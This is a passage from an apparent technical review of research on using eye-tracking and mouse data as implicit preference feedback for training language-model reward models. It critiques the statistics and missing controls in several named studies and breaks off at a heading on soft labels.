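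The averages in OASST-ETC suggest that its reading times leave out skipped words. Readers skipped 51 per cent of the words and made 0.78 fixations per word overall, or about 1.6 on each word they fixated. At roughly 0.34 seconds per fixation, this gives 0.54 seconds per fixated word, close to the reported 0.53. The number of fixations, which does include skipped words, was also higher for rejected answers, so the result doesn't seem to depend on how the researchers treated skipping.

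Readers in GREAT showed the reverse pattern, spending less total time but more time per pixel on the winning texts. If time per pixel is close to time per word, the example produces this pattern when the labels are swapped so that the 45-word answer is the preferred one. The two datasets might disagree only because the preferred answers were longer in one and shorter in the other. But winning texts in GREAT also had higher total surprisal, which would be odd if they were shorter. Since the dataset is public, anyone could test this explanation by adding text length to the regressions.

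### Controls for reading studies

To interpret dwell time as preference, a researcher first has to work out how long the text would have taken anyway. One way is to model the time $T$ that reader $i$ spends on each word $w$:

$$T_{iw} = \alpha_i + \beta_1 \text{length}_w + \beta_2 \text{frequency}_w + \beta_3 \text{surprisal}_w + \beta_4 \text{place}_w + \beta_5 \text{order}_{iw} + \gamma\, \text{chosen}_{iw} + \varepsilon_{iw}$$

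Here $\alpha_i$ is the reader's usual pace, "place" is the word's position in the answer, and "order" is whether the reader saw that answer first or second. "Chosen" is 1 if the word belongs to the answer the reader later chose, and 0 otherwise. $\gamma$ is the link between reading time and choice that remains after accounting for the other terms.

The word measures matter because preferred and rejected answers use different vocabulary. In OASST-ETC, the preferred answers had longer words on average, and reading time correlated with word length at 0.43. People still read the preferred answers faster, so correcting for word length alone would make the difference in reading time larger. Correcting for frequency and surprisal might make it smaller. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026), a study of reading in Spanish, uses two measures of word frequency so that an apparent effect of surprisal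 doesn't depend on which one is chosen.

When people read two answers to the same prompt one after the other, order matters. They may read the second faster because the two often overlap. They also can't compare the first answer with anything while reading it, so their gaze at that stage can reflect how much they like it but not whether they prefer it to the second. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* found that people read the left answer faster than the right, so researchers who show answers side by side have to control for position instead.

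Reading speed also varies. The students in GREAT ranged from basic to advanced in English, and a slow reader will spend longer on both answers. Comparing the two answers within each reader removes most of this difference, but a weaker reader may still slow down more on difficult words, and may prefer the simpler answer for that reason.

Word measures can't capture everything that makes a text slow to read, so it is more reliable to compare people who read the same pair and chose differently. If eight readers choose A and six choose B, the researcher can check whether those who chose A spent a larger share of their time on it than those who chose B. Both groups read identical texts, so length, vocabulary and clumsy sentences can't explain a difference between them, although differences in reading ability still could. OASST-ETC has at most three readers per pair, which is too few for this comparison.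 GREAT has more than a dozen readers for a typical text, so its data may already be sufficient for pairs on which the students disagreed.

Because the students gave five-point ratings, a researcher could also test whether gaze distinguishes strong preferences from weak ones among students who chose the same answer from the same pair. He et al. report how well gaze helps to predict which answer a student favoured, but not whether it predicts how strongly the student favoured it.

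## Webcam gaze and mouse movement from crowdworkers comparing chatbot answers

Raters who work from home lack laboratory eye trackers, but many have a webcam, and nearly all have a mouse or trackpad. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang and colleagues recorded gaze and mouse movement while crowdworkers questioned chatbots and judged the answers. Mouse movement predicted the workers' choices slightly better than gaze did, and the best training result came from a reward model that ignored gaze. However, the webcams located gaze so imprecisely that a better tracker might have changed how the two signals ranked.

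### The conversations

The dataset, IFLLM, comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers picked a topic from a list of Wikipedia titles that most people would recognize but not know well. They then spent at least 90 seconds asking at least three questions about it.

In the side-by-side version, two different models answered each question, and the worker said which answer was better before asking the next one. The models came from a pool of DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. In the single-answer version, one model answered, and the worker compared each answer with the previous one. Workers also rated every answer from 1 to 5. Long answers scrolled inside their boxes.

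With the workers' consent, the website recorded their gaze and mouse positions about ten times a second, along with the text character at each position. The researchers checked how much of the answers each worker had looked at and how well they had summarised the conversations, then removed 24 of the 83 workers, leaving 59.

The paper reports 695 side-by-side tasks and 641 single-answer tasks. Each task is probably a single question, not a whole conversation, because the paper calls them questions elsewhere and its later analysis of the single-answer version has far fewer comparisons than 641 conversations would produce. If so, the 695 side-by-side comparisons come from roughly 230 conversations. Just 27 workers completed 80 per cent of all tasks.

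### How a webcam estimates gaze

The website used WebGazer, free software that runs in a browser. According to *Webcams as Windows to the Mind?*, one part of WebGazer finds the pupils in the webcam image, and another converts their position into a point on the screen. The second part learns from mouse clicks, on the assumption that people look at what they click. IFLLM workers clicked eight buttons around the screen several times each, then looked at the centre so the software could check its accuracy. They could continue only if the accuracy was at least 70 per cent, which the paper doesn't convert into a distance on the screen.

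Serrano-Carot, Angele and colleagues (2026) explain in *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading* that webcams have no infrared light, so they may not pick up the steady corneal reflection that laboratory trackers use. WebGazer's developers reported an average error of 4.17 degrees, which is about 4.4 centimetres at a viewing distance of 60 centimetres. A line of 20-point text with ordinary spacing is about 8.5 millimetres high, so an error of this size covers five lines.

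The error can be much larger. Psarra, Krassanakis and Kesidis (2026), in *Systematic Performance Evaluation of WebGazer Webcam-Based Eye Tracking*, asked 20 people to look at targets on a small laptop. The average error was 10.3 degrees with 18 calibration points and 13.6 degrees with five. The smaller error is about 7.6 centimetres on that screen, which was 28.8 centimetres wide. If two answers filled the screen side by side, a horizontal error that large could make a person looking at the middle of one answer appear to be looking at the other. Psarra and colleagues used WebGazer's 2016 version and only one click per calibration point, so the IFLLM recordings may be more accurate.

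Serrano-Carot and colleagues tested a more accurate system, Labvanced, by recording 42 readers with a webcam and a laboratory tracker at the same time. They used letters so large that a 12-word sentence filled three or four lines across the whole screen. The webcam's horizontal errors averaged nearly zero but had a standard deviation of 5 degrees. Its vertical estimates were off by an average of 3.5 degrees, mostly in the same direction. In the webcam data, readers skipped more than half of the target words on first reading, compared with about a fifth in the laboratory tracker's data.

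Even so, with enough data, the webcam recordings of 66 people who took part at home showed that they looked longer at rare words than at common ones. Webcams can therefore reveal average reading patterns, even when they can't identify which word one person is reading at a given moment.

Webcams are more suitable for telling which of two large areas someone is looking at. *Online eye tracking and real-time sentence processing* notes that an early validation study advised against using webcams for reading research, but that Yang and Krajbich later used WebGazer to replicate the link between gaze and choice. However, Serrano-Carot and colleagues describe two studies in which effects appeared roughly 300 to 800 milliseconds later in webcam data than in laboratory data, a delay that would blur most of the gaze cascade.

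WebGazer also makes it hard to separate gaze from mouse movement. By default, it keeps recalibrating during use, on the assumption that people are looking wherever they move or click the mouse. If the IFLLM website left this feature on, the mouse influenced the gaze estimates. The instructions also encouraged workers to move the mouse to where they were looking, so their mouse movements may not resemble those of ordinary chatbot users.

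### Reading on the left and on the right

Workers reached the end of short answers quickly and then went back over the text. With longer answers, they advanced more slowly and spent more time near the beginning. When only one answer was on the screen, they finished it early and had time to reread parts of it.

Where people looked within an answer also seemed to depend on which side of the screen it was on. Gaze was concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer, while on the left-hand answer it fell more on the end of the first line and the start of the following lines. Chang and colleagues conclude that the layout changes where people pay attention.

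Webcam error could create much of this pattern. In both of Serrano-Carot and colleagues' laboratory experiments, the webcam placed gaze too close to the centre of the screen horizontally. In a side-by-side comparison, this error would shift measured gaze towards the ends of lines in the left answer and the beginnings of lines in the right answer. Serrano-Carot and colleagues used different software, so this is only a possible explanation, but a few trials with a laboratory tracker could test it.

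Reading order may also be a simpler explanation for why people seemed to read the left answer faster. The researchers plotted the average position in each answer against the share of the session that had passed. Someone who reads the left answer first will reach its end earlier in the session, even if they read both at the same speed.

Workers read in very different ways. Some read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and then returned to earlier text, and some barely read the answer. A short dwell time could therefore mean that a worker disliked the answer, read quickly, or wasn't doing the job properly.

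Mouse position matched gaze position only weakly for short answers but strongly for medium and long ones. The researchers attribute this to workers having to move the mouse into the box to scroll. But scrolling can also produce a match when the mouse stays still. As the text moves up, later characters pass under both the mouse and the eyes, so both recorded positions advance through the answer. The mouse can therefore serve as a rough record of how far someone has read, but this doesn't show that it traces their eyes from line to line.

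### Predicting which answer workers preferred

The choices were hard to predict from the text alone. All four chatbots were good, and workers knew little about the topics, so obvious errors seldom determined which answer they chose. The researchers mainly used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many small decision trees. Its inputs were the lengths of the question and answers and measures of gaze and mouse movement, such as the time spent on each answer and the furthest character reached. They tested it with five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the comparisons at a time and testing on the rest.

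| Model | Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without training | text | 53.0% |
| ModernBERT, a small language model | text | 55.5% |
| ModernBERT | text, gaze and mouse | 59.0% |
| Random forest | all features | 60.7% |
| Random forest | 50 selected features, without mouse | 60.9% |
| Random forest | 50 selected features, without gaze | 62.7% |
| Random forest | 50 selected features | 64.2% |

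Adding gaze to the mouse data improved accuracy by 1.5 points, or about ten of the 695 comparisons. The reported standard errors for the forests are around 1 point, but they would normally be about 1.8 points even if the 695 comparisons were independent. The data can't show with any confidence that adding gaze to the mouse data helped, or that mouse data worked better than gaze data.

Feature selection creates a further problem. The paper describes training a forest on all the data, keeping the 50 features with the highest weights, and only then running the cross-validation. The test comparisons therefore helped to choose the features. This selection will tend to keep a feature that is pure noise but happens to correlate with the labels in this dataset. The feature will then seem to work on the test comparisons too, because they helped to select it.

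The feature list has roughly 140 entries, so selection could easily have picked some that predicted preference only by chance. The forest with all the features avoids this problem, and it scored 60.7 per cent. Some of the 3.5-point improvement after selection may be real, since removing useless features can help a small model. The researchers report results without gaze and without the mouse only for the selected features, so the paper has no estimate of gaze's contribution that avoids the selection problem.

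It also doesn't mention keeping all of a worker's comparisons in the same fold. Because 27 workers completed most of the tasks, a random split would put nearly every active worker in both the training and test sets. It would also split up conversations, in which the same two chatbots answered every question. A forest could then benefit from learning one worker's habits. This may not have mattered much, because adding which of the five most active workers made each choice as an input didn't improve the forest's predictions. But the results don't show how well the forest would predict a new person's choices.

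The comparison with text-only models is also uneven. The paper doesn't report a random forest that used only the lengths of the question and answers, so some of the difference between 55.5 and 60.9 per cent could come from using a different kind of model. The comparison is fairer for ModernBERT, which improved by 3.5 points when the researchers added the gaze and mouse measures, but the standard errors of its two scores were 3.5 and 1.9 points.

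Some of the mouse signal may come from workers responding to the preference questions. These questions were below the chatbot answers, and some mouse measures include the time spent responding. If the "left" and "right" options were below the matching answers, a worker moving the mouse to one of them could easily cross that answer's box on the way. This would be comparable to the last fixation in gaze data. Other measures leave out the estimated response time, and a forest restricted to those would be more informative.

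Several of the most important features measured time. Workers were more likely to prefer the right-hand answer if they had read further into it, which fits the earlier example of a rater who stops reading an answer because it is clearly worse. Gaze had more weight in the random forest when answers were short enough to read without scrolling. None of the features counted gaze transitions or recorded the last fixation, so the study didn't test the measures that did best with AI images.

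### Training on predicted preferences

Chang and colleagues then used the predictions to train eight small language models with one to four billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate the chatbots' answers, then trained it with DPO. For DPO, they replaced the workers' labels with one reward model's predictions for comparisons outside that model's training folds. GPT-4.1 mini scored each language model's answers to 300 new questions on a scale from 1 to 10, before and after DPO.

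| Source of the labels | Agreement with workers' labels | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Workers themselves | 100% | 0.108 |
| Text only (ModernBERT) | 55.5% | 0.122 |
| Gaze without mouse | 60.9% | 0.111 |
| Gaze and mouse | 64.2% | 0.189 |
| Mouse without gaze | 62.7% | 0.345 |

The standard error of each gain is about 0.05. Labels predicted from mouse movement produced about three times the gain of the workers' own labels, even though the two disagreed 37 per cent of the time. They also produced larger gains than labels predicted from gaze and mouse movement together, which had matched the workers' labels more often. Agreement with the workers therefore did not determine the gains.

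The researchers attribute the first result to weighting by confidence. A reward model gives each prediction a probability, and they used a variant of DPO that gives more weight to confident predictions. The workers' labels had no probabilities, so the researchers used ordinary DPO, which weighted every label equally.

That could be part of the answer, but it means the two sets of labels were used with different training methods. Confidence weighting alone can't explain the result, since the text-only model also used it and gained only 0.122. A fair comparison would either train on the mouse predictions with ordinary DPO or weight the workers' labels too. The workers already rated each answer from 1 to 5, and those ratings could supply the weights, so that a choice between answers rated 5 and 2 counts for more than one between answers rated 4 and 3. The paper doesn't analyse these ratings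 in the side-by-side comparisons.

The researchers suggest that adding gaze did harm because the forest overfitted to noise in the gaze data, which made the trained models worse at writing long answers. But a forest that had overfitted to noise should predict new choices less well, and adding gaze raised accuracy from 62.7 to 64.2 per cent. Selecting features on all the data could have hidden the overfitting by inflating the second figure. Otherwise, chance may explain part of the difference in training results.

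The results for the mouse-only labels could well be due to chance. These labels improved all eight models, but they beat the labels from gaze and mouse together in only five. Their advantage over the workers' own labels shrinks from 0.24 to 0.15 without one model, OLMo2. All eight models learned from the same few hundred predictions, so a lucky set would have helped them all. The reported standard errors reflect variation between the test answers and don't account for this. Repeating the experiment with different folds would show how much the gains depend on the set of predictions.

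### What human judges thought

The researchers spent $270 checking the AI judge. For 30 questions, two experienced crowdworkers compared the answers that Llama 3.2 3B, one of the trained models, gave before and after DPO. Before rating each answer, they had to look up one of its claims online.

After DPO with labels from both gaze and mouse movement, the new answer got a higher overall rating in 22 of 60 judgements and a lower one in 9. After DPO with text-only labels, it got a higher rating in 15 of 59 and a lower one in 19. People found the gaze-and-mouse version's answers more relevant, and perhaps more factual, but slightly less informative.

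This modestly supports using behaviour to predict preferences, but it doesn't support leaving gaze out, because the human judges never saw answers from the mouse-only version. The check also used one of the three models for which the AI judge had favoured gaze and mouse together over the mouse alone. Agreement between the two workers was low, with rank correlations of 0.25 for one version's overall ratings and 0.35 for the other's. The paper's tables also give inconsistent values for the average change in human ratings for the text-only version, −0.05 in one and −0.41 in another.

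### Gaze as one kind of implicit feedback

Implicit feedback is information about what people want that comes from their ordinary behaviour, without asking them. Search engines have long used clicks this way. It is attractive for chatbots because only 1 to 3 per cent of users click thumbs up or thumbs down, according to research that Chang and colleagues cite. When a conversation has no rating, predicting one with 60 per cent accuracy is useful, especially to a company with millions of conversations.

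Most chatbots show one answer at a time, so the single-answer version of the experiment is closer to ordinary use. In that version, 70 per cent of the labels favoured the current answer over the previous one, and the researchers discarded many of these to balance the two outcomes. On the remaining 248 comparisons, the forest was right 62.9 per cent of the time with both signals, 60.9 per cent without gaze and 60.1 per cent without the mouse. With standard errors of 2 to 4 points, these results are indistinguishable. When a forest predicted the 1-to-5 rating of a single answer, gaze, mouse and text length together explained only about 5 per cent of the variation. Ratings were hard to predict because workers used the scale differently and rarely changed their rating within a session, but the result still suggests that the strength of a preference is difficult to infer from behaviour.

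The case for implicit feedback is therefore stronger than the case for gaze. Reading time and the point where someone stops reading seem to carry some information about preference, and a website can estimate both without a camera. For long answers, scroll position alone might provide much of that information. Gaze is more clearly useful for short answers, which people can read without touching the mouse. The forest relied on gaze more for these answers, which is the most encouraging result for eye tracking in the study.

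IFLLM can't show whether webcam gaze did poorly because gaze reveals little about people's preferences or because the webcam often measured it inaccurately. Researchers could find out by recording the same comparisons with a webcam, a laboratory eye tracker and a mouse. If adding the laboratory gaze data to a log of scrolling and reading time also didn't improve predictions of preference, better cameras wouldn't help.

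## Training experiments that put gaze into reward models and preference optimisation

Most experiments that train language models with gaze use synthetic gaze, which a separate model predicts from the text, instead of recording people as they look at the outputs. This makes it practical to add gaze to any preference dataset, and several papers report better reward models or faster training. But a prediction made from the text can't show what a particular rater preferred, and the papers leave out the controls needed to show where the gains come from.

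### GazeReward

*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) introduced GazeReward, a reward model that receives predicted eye movements along with the text. A gaze predictor assigns each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt and answer between one and five numbers, such as its total reading time. A small network, the projector, turns each token's numbers into a vector of the same size as the reward model's embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside a language model. The reward model computes a single score from both sets of vectors. Training uses the usual Bradley-Terry loss and leaves the gaze predictor unchanged.

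The researchers tried two ways of combining the gaze and text vectors. GazeConcat places the gaze vectors in front of the text vectors, which roughly doubles the length of the input. GazeAdd adds each gaze vector to the text vector for the same token. Because the predictor and the reward model split words into tokens differently, GazeAdd has to redistribute the predicted reading times. If the predictor splits a word into two tokens with reading times of 1 and 2, and the reward model splits it into three, each of the three gets 1. The researchers couldn't do this for Mistral 7B, one of their three base models.

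They also used two gaze predictors, one that predicted only total reading time and one that predicted five measures. Both were trained on recordings of people reading English texts, not choosing between answers. The preference data came from OASST1 (6,567 training pairs and 416 test pairs) and HelpSteer2 (5,938 and 364), in which people had rated answers for helpfulness. The table shows how often each reward model gave the preferred answer the higher score, averaged over three training runs.

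| Dataset and base model | Without gaze | Best version with gaze | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 4.3 | 6.6% |
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 6.0 | 9.2% |
| OASST1, Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 4.7 | 7.1% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.7% | 62.3% | 7.6 | 13.9% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 62.4% | 9.1 | 17.0% |
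| HelpSteer2, Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 58.7% | 4.6 | 8.5% |

The paper's claim of "accuracy gains of over 10%" refers to relative gains, and no gain on these two datasets reaches 10 percentage points. The table shows only the best version for each base model. Across all 15 combinations of base model, gaze measures and method, the average gain was 3.8 points on OASST1 and 5.5 on HelpSteer2.

Every combination beat its baseline on both datasets, so the improvement probably isn't a fluke of one setup. The size of the improvement is less certain, because all the combinations were tested on the same few hundred pairs. If two models disagree on a quarter of the 416 OASST1 pairs, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

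### Weak baselines

Random guessing would be right half the time, so the HelpSteer2 baselines had learned very little. The baselines did even worse on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The three models trained on OASST1 without gaze scored 46.9, 50.9 and 41.2 per cent. The best versions with gaze scored 58.4, 58.5 and 60.5 per cent.

The last of these, for Mistral, is a relative gain of 46.9 per cent, the largest in the paper. But reversing every prediction of the Mistral baseline would have given 58.8 per cent accuracy, almost as good as adding gaze. Leading reward models had passed 90 per cent on RewardBench by the end of 2024. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues attribute their low scores to small base models and little training data, and don't claim to compete with larger reward models.

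A weak reward model can benefit from almost any useful information about the text. In the OASST-ETC data that Lopez-Cardona and colleagues collected later, synthetic first fixation durations were slightly shorter for preferred answers ($d$ = −0.22). If the differences follow a normal distribution, picking the answer with the shorter predicted duration would identify the preferred one about 59 per cent of the time. The predicted duration is only a crude summary of the wording, and a strong reward model would probably already have learned whatever it reflects, so the gains might shrink or disappear with a better baseline.

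### Blurring the predicted gaze

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, rebuilt GazeReward with one change. During a fixation, readers of English take in about 3 or 4 letters to the left and 14 or 15 to the right. The researchers therefore spread each token's predicted reading time over its neighbours:

$$g_i = \sum_j T_j\, \frac{k_{j \to i}}{\sum_m k_{j \to m}}, \qquad k_{j \to i} = \exp\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

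Here $T_j$ is the predicted reading time of token $j$, and $g_i$ is the blurred reading time of token $i$. The width $\sigma$ can differ between the left and right sides, and the reward model learns both widths during training. The researchers compared several kinds of blurring on OASST1, using Llama 3 8B and GazeConcat, with six runs of each:

| Treatment of the reading times | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
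|---|---|---|
| No blurring | 69.2% | 4.9 |
| Spread evenly, one token left and four right | 70.2% | 1.2 |
| Fixed widths, wider on the right | 71.5% | 2.3 |
| One learned width for both sides | 74.2% | 1.9 |
| Separate learned widths | 74.8% | 1.3 |

Blurring the predicted times adds no information and makes it harder to see which word was slow. A lopsided window like a human reader's did only slightly better than a symmetrical one, and on HelpSteer2 the learned window extended further to the left.

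Lee and colleagues suggest that blurring stabilises training by weakening isolated, noisy values. The large variation between runs without blurring supports this. For example, five runs at 71.2 per cent and one at 59.2 would produce the reported average and standard deviation. In that case, blurring could raise the average by 2 points just by preventing the failed run, which would explain only part of the 5.6-point gain.

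Blurring helped most on UltraFeedback, where it raised accuracy from 65.7 to 74.2 per cent. UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI model, so the method had no human gaze or human preference to recover. The paper also doesn't include a reward model without gaze, so it shows that blurred synthetic gaze works better than unblurred, but not that either works better than text alone.

### Spreading the reward over an answer

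In RLHF, the reward model usually gives one score for a whole answer, and the language model has to work out which tokens earned it. Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, tried two ways of using synthetic gaze at this stage. GazeRM uses a GazeReward model to score the answers. GazeDistrib keeps an ordinary reward model but divides its score $R$ among the tokens according to their predicted reading times $t_i$:

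$$r_i = R\, \frac{e^{t_i}}{\sum_j e^{t_j}}$$

Because of the exponentials, the division of the reward depends on the unit of time. In the earlier reading example, the words "The Northern Loaf" had total reading times of 0, 400 and 240 milliseconds. The three words get 26.6, 39.6 and 33.8 per cent of the reward if times are in seconds, but 1.5, 82.0 and 16.5 per cent if they are in tenths of a second.

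The researchers trained two language models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used a separate reward model, which they hadn't used in training, to measure how much the outputs improved over the starting model's, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Method | LLaMA 7B: steps to converge | LLaMA 7B: improvement in score | Mistral 7B: steps to converge | Mistral 7B: improvement in score |
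|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 41.4 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 53.4 | 1.21 ± 0.15 |
| GazeRM | 28.3 | 1.19 ± 0.10 | 29.2 | 1.10 ± 0.31 |
| GazeDistrib | 22.3 | 1.22 ± 0.12 | 30.6 | 1.16 ± 0.25 |

Both methods converged 1.5 to 1.9 times faster, but final quality didn't clearly change. With GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, the speed-up was about 1.3 times. One would expect similar final quality from GazeDistrib. Its token rewards always add up to $R$, so dividing the score differently doesn't change which answers earn the most.

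The faster convergence may have little to do with gaze. Galliamov and colleagues describe earlier work by Chan and colleagues, who divided the reward according to the reward model's own attention weights and also found faster convergence. Giving the language model feedback throughout the answer might be enough to speed up convergence. Galliamov and colleagues compared GazeDistrib only with a single reward for the whole answer. To test whether gaze matters, they would also need to compare GazeDistrib with an even split of the reward, a random split and Chan's method.

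A much simpler rule that gave more reward to verbs and nouns might also work, without any eye-tracking data. It would produce a pattern similar to that of the gaze model, whose weights averaged 0.27 for verbs, 0.23 for nouns and only 0.04 for determiners such as "the".

The result for GazeRM is harder to interpret because GazeRM changes the reward model itself. If the new model's scores are more spread out, they can have a stronger effect on the language model and speed up training regardless of their accuracy. The preprint doesn't compare the two models' score ranges or define when a run has converged.

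### Building preference pairs from gaze

Gaze can also enter training through the labels. Kiegeland, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, used eye-tracking feedback with DPO to make a language model write text with a chosen sentiment. According to *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025), this was the first study to combine explicit feedback with feedback from gaze, and introduced a new way to generate DPO datasets. The language model learns from the resulting pairs, so it doesn't need eye tracking once it is trained.

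Lopez-Cardona and colleagues object that the method is specific to one task and dataset and that its ranking rules make limited use of the gaze data. Comparisons of chatbot answers raise a more basic problem, because a developer must first know which gaze pattern indicates preference. The reading measures in OASST-ETC and GREAT have opposite relationships to preference, so a rule based on one dataset could choose the wrong answer more often than not in the other.

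### Adding gaze to the DPO loss

Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, used real gaze to help a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model judge whether sentences were grammatical. Their data came from 38 people and 153 pairs of sentences, each with a grammatical and an ungrammatical version. Each person read only one version. The researchers trained the model with DPO to prefer the grammatical version and added a second term to the loss:

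$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha \cos(h_1, h_0)\, \lVert g_1 - g_0 \rVert$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_0$ are the model's internal representations of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors $g_1$ and $g_0$ contain gaze measures from one reader of each sentence. The extra term pushes the two representations apart, more strongly when the readers' gaze differed more. The constant $\alpha$ sets the term's overall strength.

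The researchers tested the trained models on other sentences without any gaze data. "Familiar" sentences resembled the training data in their constructions and vocabulary.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar sentences | Accuracy, unfamiliar sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.6% | 72.9% |
| DPO alone | 72.6% | 67.2% |
| DPO with the extra term, but no gaze | 76.2% | 73.7% |
| DPO with durations and counts from gaze | 80.2% | 79.3% |
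| The same, averaged across readers | 79.8% | 78.2% |
| DPO with gaze counts only | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| The same, averaged across readers | 76.2% | 73.1% |
| Averaged counts, plus synthetic gaze for 30 more pairs | 76.2% | 73.5% |

On familiar sentences, gaze-augmented training beat ordinary DPO by 7.6 points, while a version that pushed the representations apart without gaze beat it by 3.6. Gaze seems to account for the other 4 points, and for almost 6 points on unfamiliar sentences.

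However, removing gaze probably also changed the strength of the extra term. The gaze distance is fixed for each training example, so it acts as a weight on the cosine. Without gaze, that weight is presumably 1. (The paper describes it as zero, but that would remove the extra term and make the method identical to ordinary DPO.) The full set has about 30 gaze measures. If the researchers standardised them, the distance between two unrelated readers would typically be around $\sqrt{60}$, or 7.7. The extra term would then be almost eight times as strong with gaze as without it at the same $\alpha$, and the researchers tried only two values of $\alpha$, 0.05 and 0.10.

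Averaging gaze across readers removes personal differences in reading style, so it should give a cleaner measure of how differently people read the two sentences. It also shrinks the distances. If the gaze differences between sentences were what helped, averaging should have improved the results or at least done no harm. With counts alone, it removed the whole gain over the version without gaze, which suggests that the strength of the push mattered. With durations included, averaging lowered the result by only about a point, perhaps because the distances stayed large. Shuffling the gaze distances among the sentence pairs would settle this, since it would keep the average strength but break the link between each distance and its sentences.

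Adding synthetic gaze for 30 more pairs made almost no difference. Bondar and colleagues note that this was a small test with limited gaze measures. Grammaticality also differs from preference because the correct label doesn't depend on the rater. Still, the design has a practical advantage over GazeReward because it can use real gaze during training without needing any afterwards.

### What synthetic gaze can and cannot add

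Suppose two raters read the same pair of answers. One reads both carefully and picks A without hesitation, while the other skips half of B, wavers and picks B. A gaze predictor gives both raters exactly the same synthetic gaze, because it receives the same text each time. If $x$ is the prompt and the two answers, $Y$ is the rater's label and $G = f(x)$ is the synthetic gaze, then

$$P(Y \mid x, G) = P(Y \mid x)$$

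Synthetic gaze is predicted from the text, so it adds no information about the label beyond the text itself. It can't show that a rater was unsure, skipped a paragraph or had unusual tastes, so it can't support the claim that gaze indicates how strong or reliable a rater's preference is.

The equation describes the information available, though, and no reward model uses all of it. One trained on only 6,000 pairs may miss information that a gaze predictor makes easy to find. If synthetic gaze improves such a model, the improvement must come from what the predictor has learned about reading in general, from the extra parameters and input positions, or from changes in how training behaves.

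The predictor adds some human data from outside the preference dataset, but it learned from small sets of recordings. The Dundee corpus has 20 readers and about 59,000 tokens, and Provo has fewer than 3,000 tokens. Reading times also depend largely on the length, frequency and surprisal of words, and a language model with 8 billion parameters already has good information about all three. The predictor might still help by making these properties explicit, but it probably adds little that the model doesn't already have.

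Extra parameters alone are an unlikely explanation. GazeReward's projector has 0.53 million parameters, while training also adjusted the reward model's embedding layer, which has about 525 million in Llama 3 8B. The extra input positions in GazeConcat may matter more, since the reward model could use them for additional computation regardless of what they contain.

The projector may also discard much of the detail in the predicted reading times. With one gaze measure, it computes $wt + b$, where $t$ is the reading time, $w$ is a vector of weights and $b$ is a vector of constants, then rescales the result to a fixed mean and spread. Rescaling $w + b/t$ would give the same result. Raising the reading time from 10 to 12 changes $w + b/t$ by only $0.017b$ before rescaling. A time of zero, which the researchers assign to formatting markers, stands out much more. Unless training makes $b$ very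 large, the reward model can easily distinguish words from markers but can barely distinguish one slow word from another.

The gains could plausibly come from changes in training behaviour, which would not require the predicted reading times to resemble real ones. The projector randomly switches off some of its values during training, so GazeAdd adds noise to the text embeddings, which can reduce overfitting. The benefits of blurring also suggest that training stability matters.

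### Controls that would separate the explanations

Researchers could replace the synthetic gaze in GazeReward with other inputs and keep everything else the same, including the number of parameters.

| Replacement | What it would mean if the gain remained |
|---|---|
| The same number for every token | The extra parameters or input positions are enough |
| Random numbers | Noise during training may also help |
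| Predicted reading times, shuffled among the tokens of each answer | It doesn't matter which words were slow |
| Word length, frequency and surprisal | Ordinary word statistics can replace eye tracking |

If synthetic gaze outperformed all four simpler inputs, the predictor would probably have learned something useful about reading that they don't capture. Even then, synthetic gaze would give developers information about the texts but not about individual raters.

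None of the papers reports these controls. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared GazeReward only with the same model without gaze, and Lee and colleagues compared different ways of blurring the gaze. Galliamov and colleagues didn't test another way of dividing the reward. Bondar and colleagues came closest by removing gaze from their extra loss term, but they didn't shuffle the gaze or match the term's strength.

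The first set of controls would take few resources. GazeReward's code and data are public, and each training run took 20 to 50 hours on one GPU. Testing all four replacements on one dataset and one base model, with three runs each, would take 240 to 600 GPU-hours. The comparison should also include a much stronger text-only reward model, to check whether any gain remains when the baseline is strong.

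### Training on real gaze from comparisons

Real gaze can contain information about the rater that the text doesn't, but very few training experiments use it. The GREAT reward model used gaze recorded before the comparison, and IFLLM used imprecise webcam gaze. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) uses real human fixations to train models to read charts, count objects and search images, rather than to learn preferences. As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a reward model on laboratory gaze recorded while people compared two outputs side by side.

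Such an experiment would also need a control that replaces each rater's gaze with that of another rater who saw the same pair and gave the same label. Matching the labels ensures that gaze can't help merely by revealing which output the rater chose. If the gain remained after the swap, the gaze would contain information about the outputs that a better model might learn directly. If the gain disappeared, the gaze would contain information about the individual rater.

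## Using gaze to weight, filter or check preference labels

A developer who already has a preference label can use gaze data to decide how far to trust it. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest giving confident choices more weight in training, removing uncertain ones, or sending ambiguous pairs for a second review. Gaze data could also reveal raters who never read one of the answers. At the accuracy achieved so far, weighting and filtering labels by gaze would help very little, and asking raters how sure they are would probably work better. Using gaze to check whether raters read the answers looks more promising.

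### Soft labels

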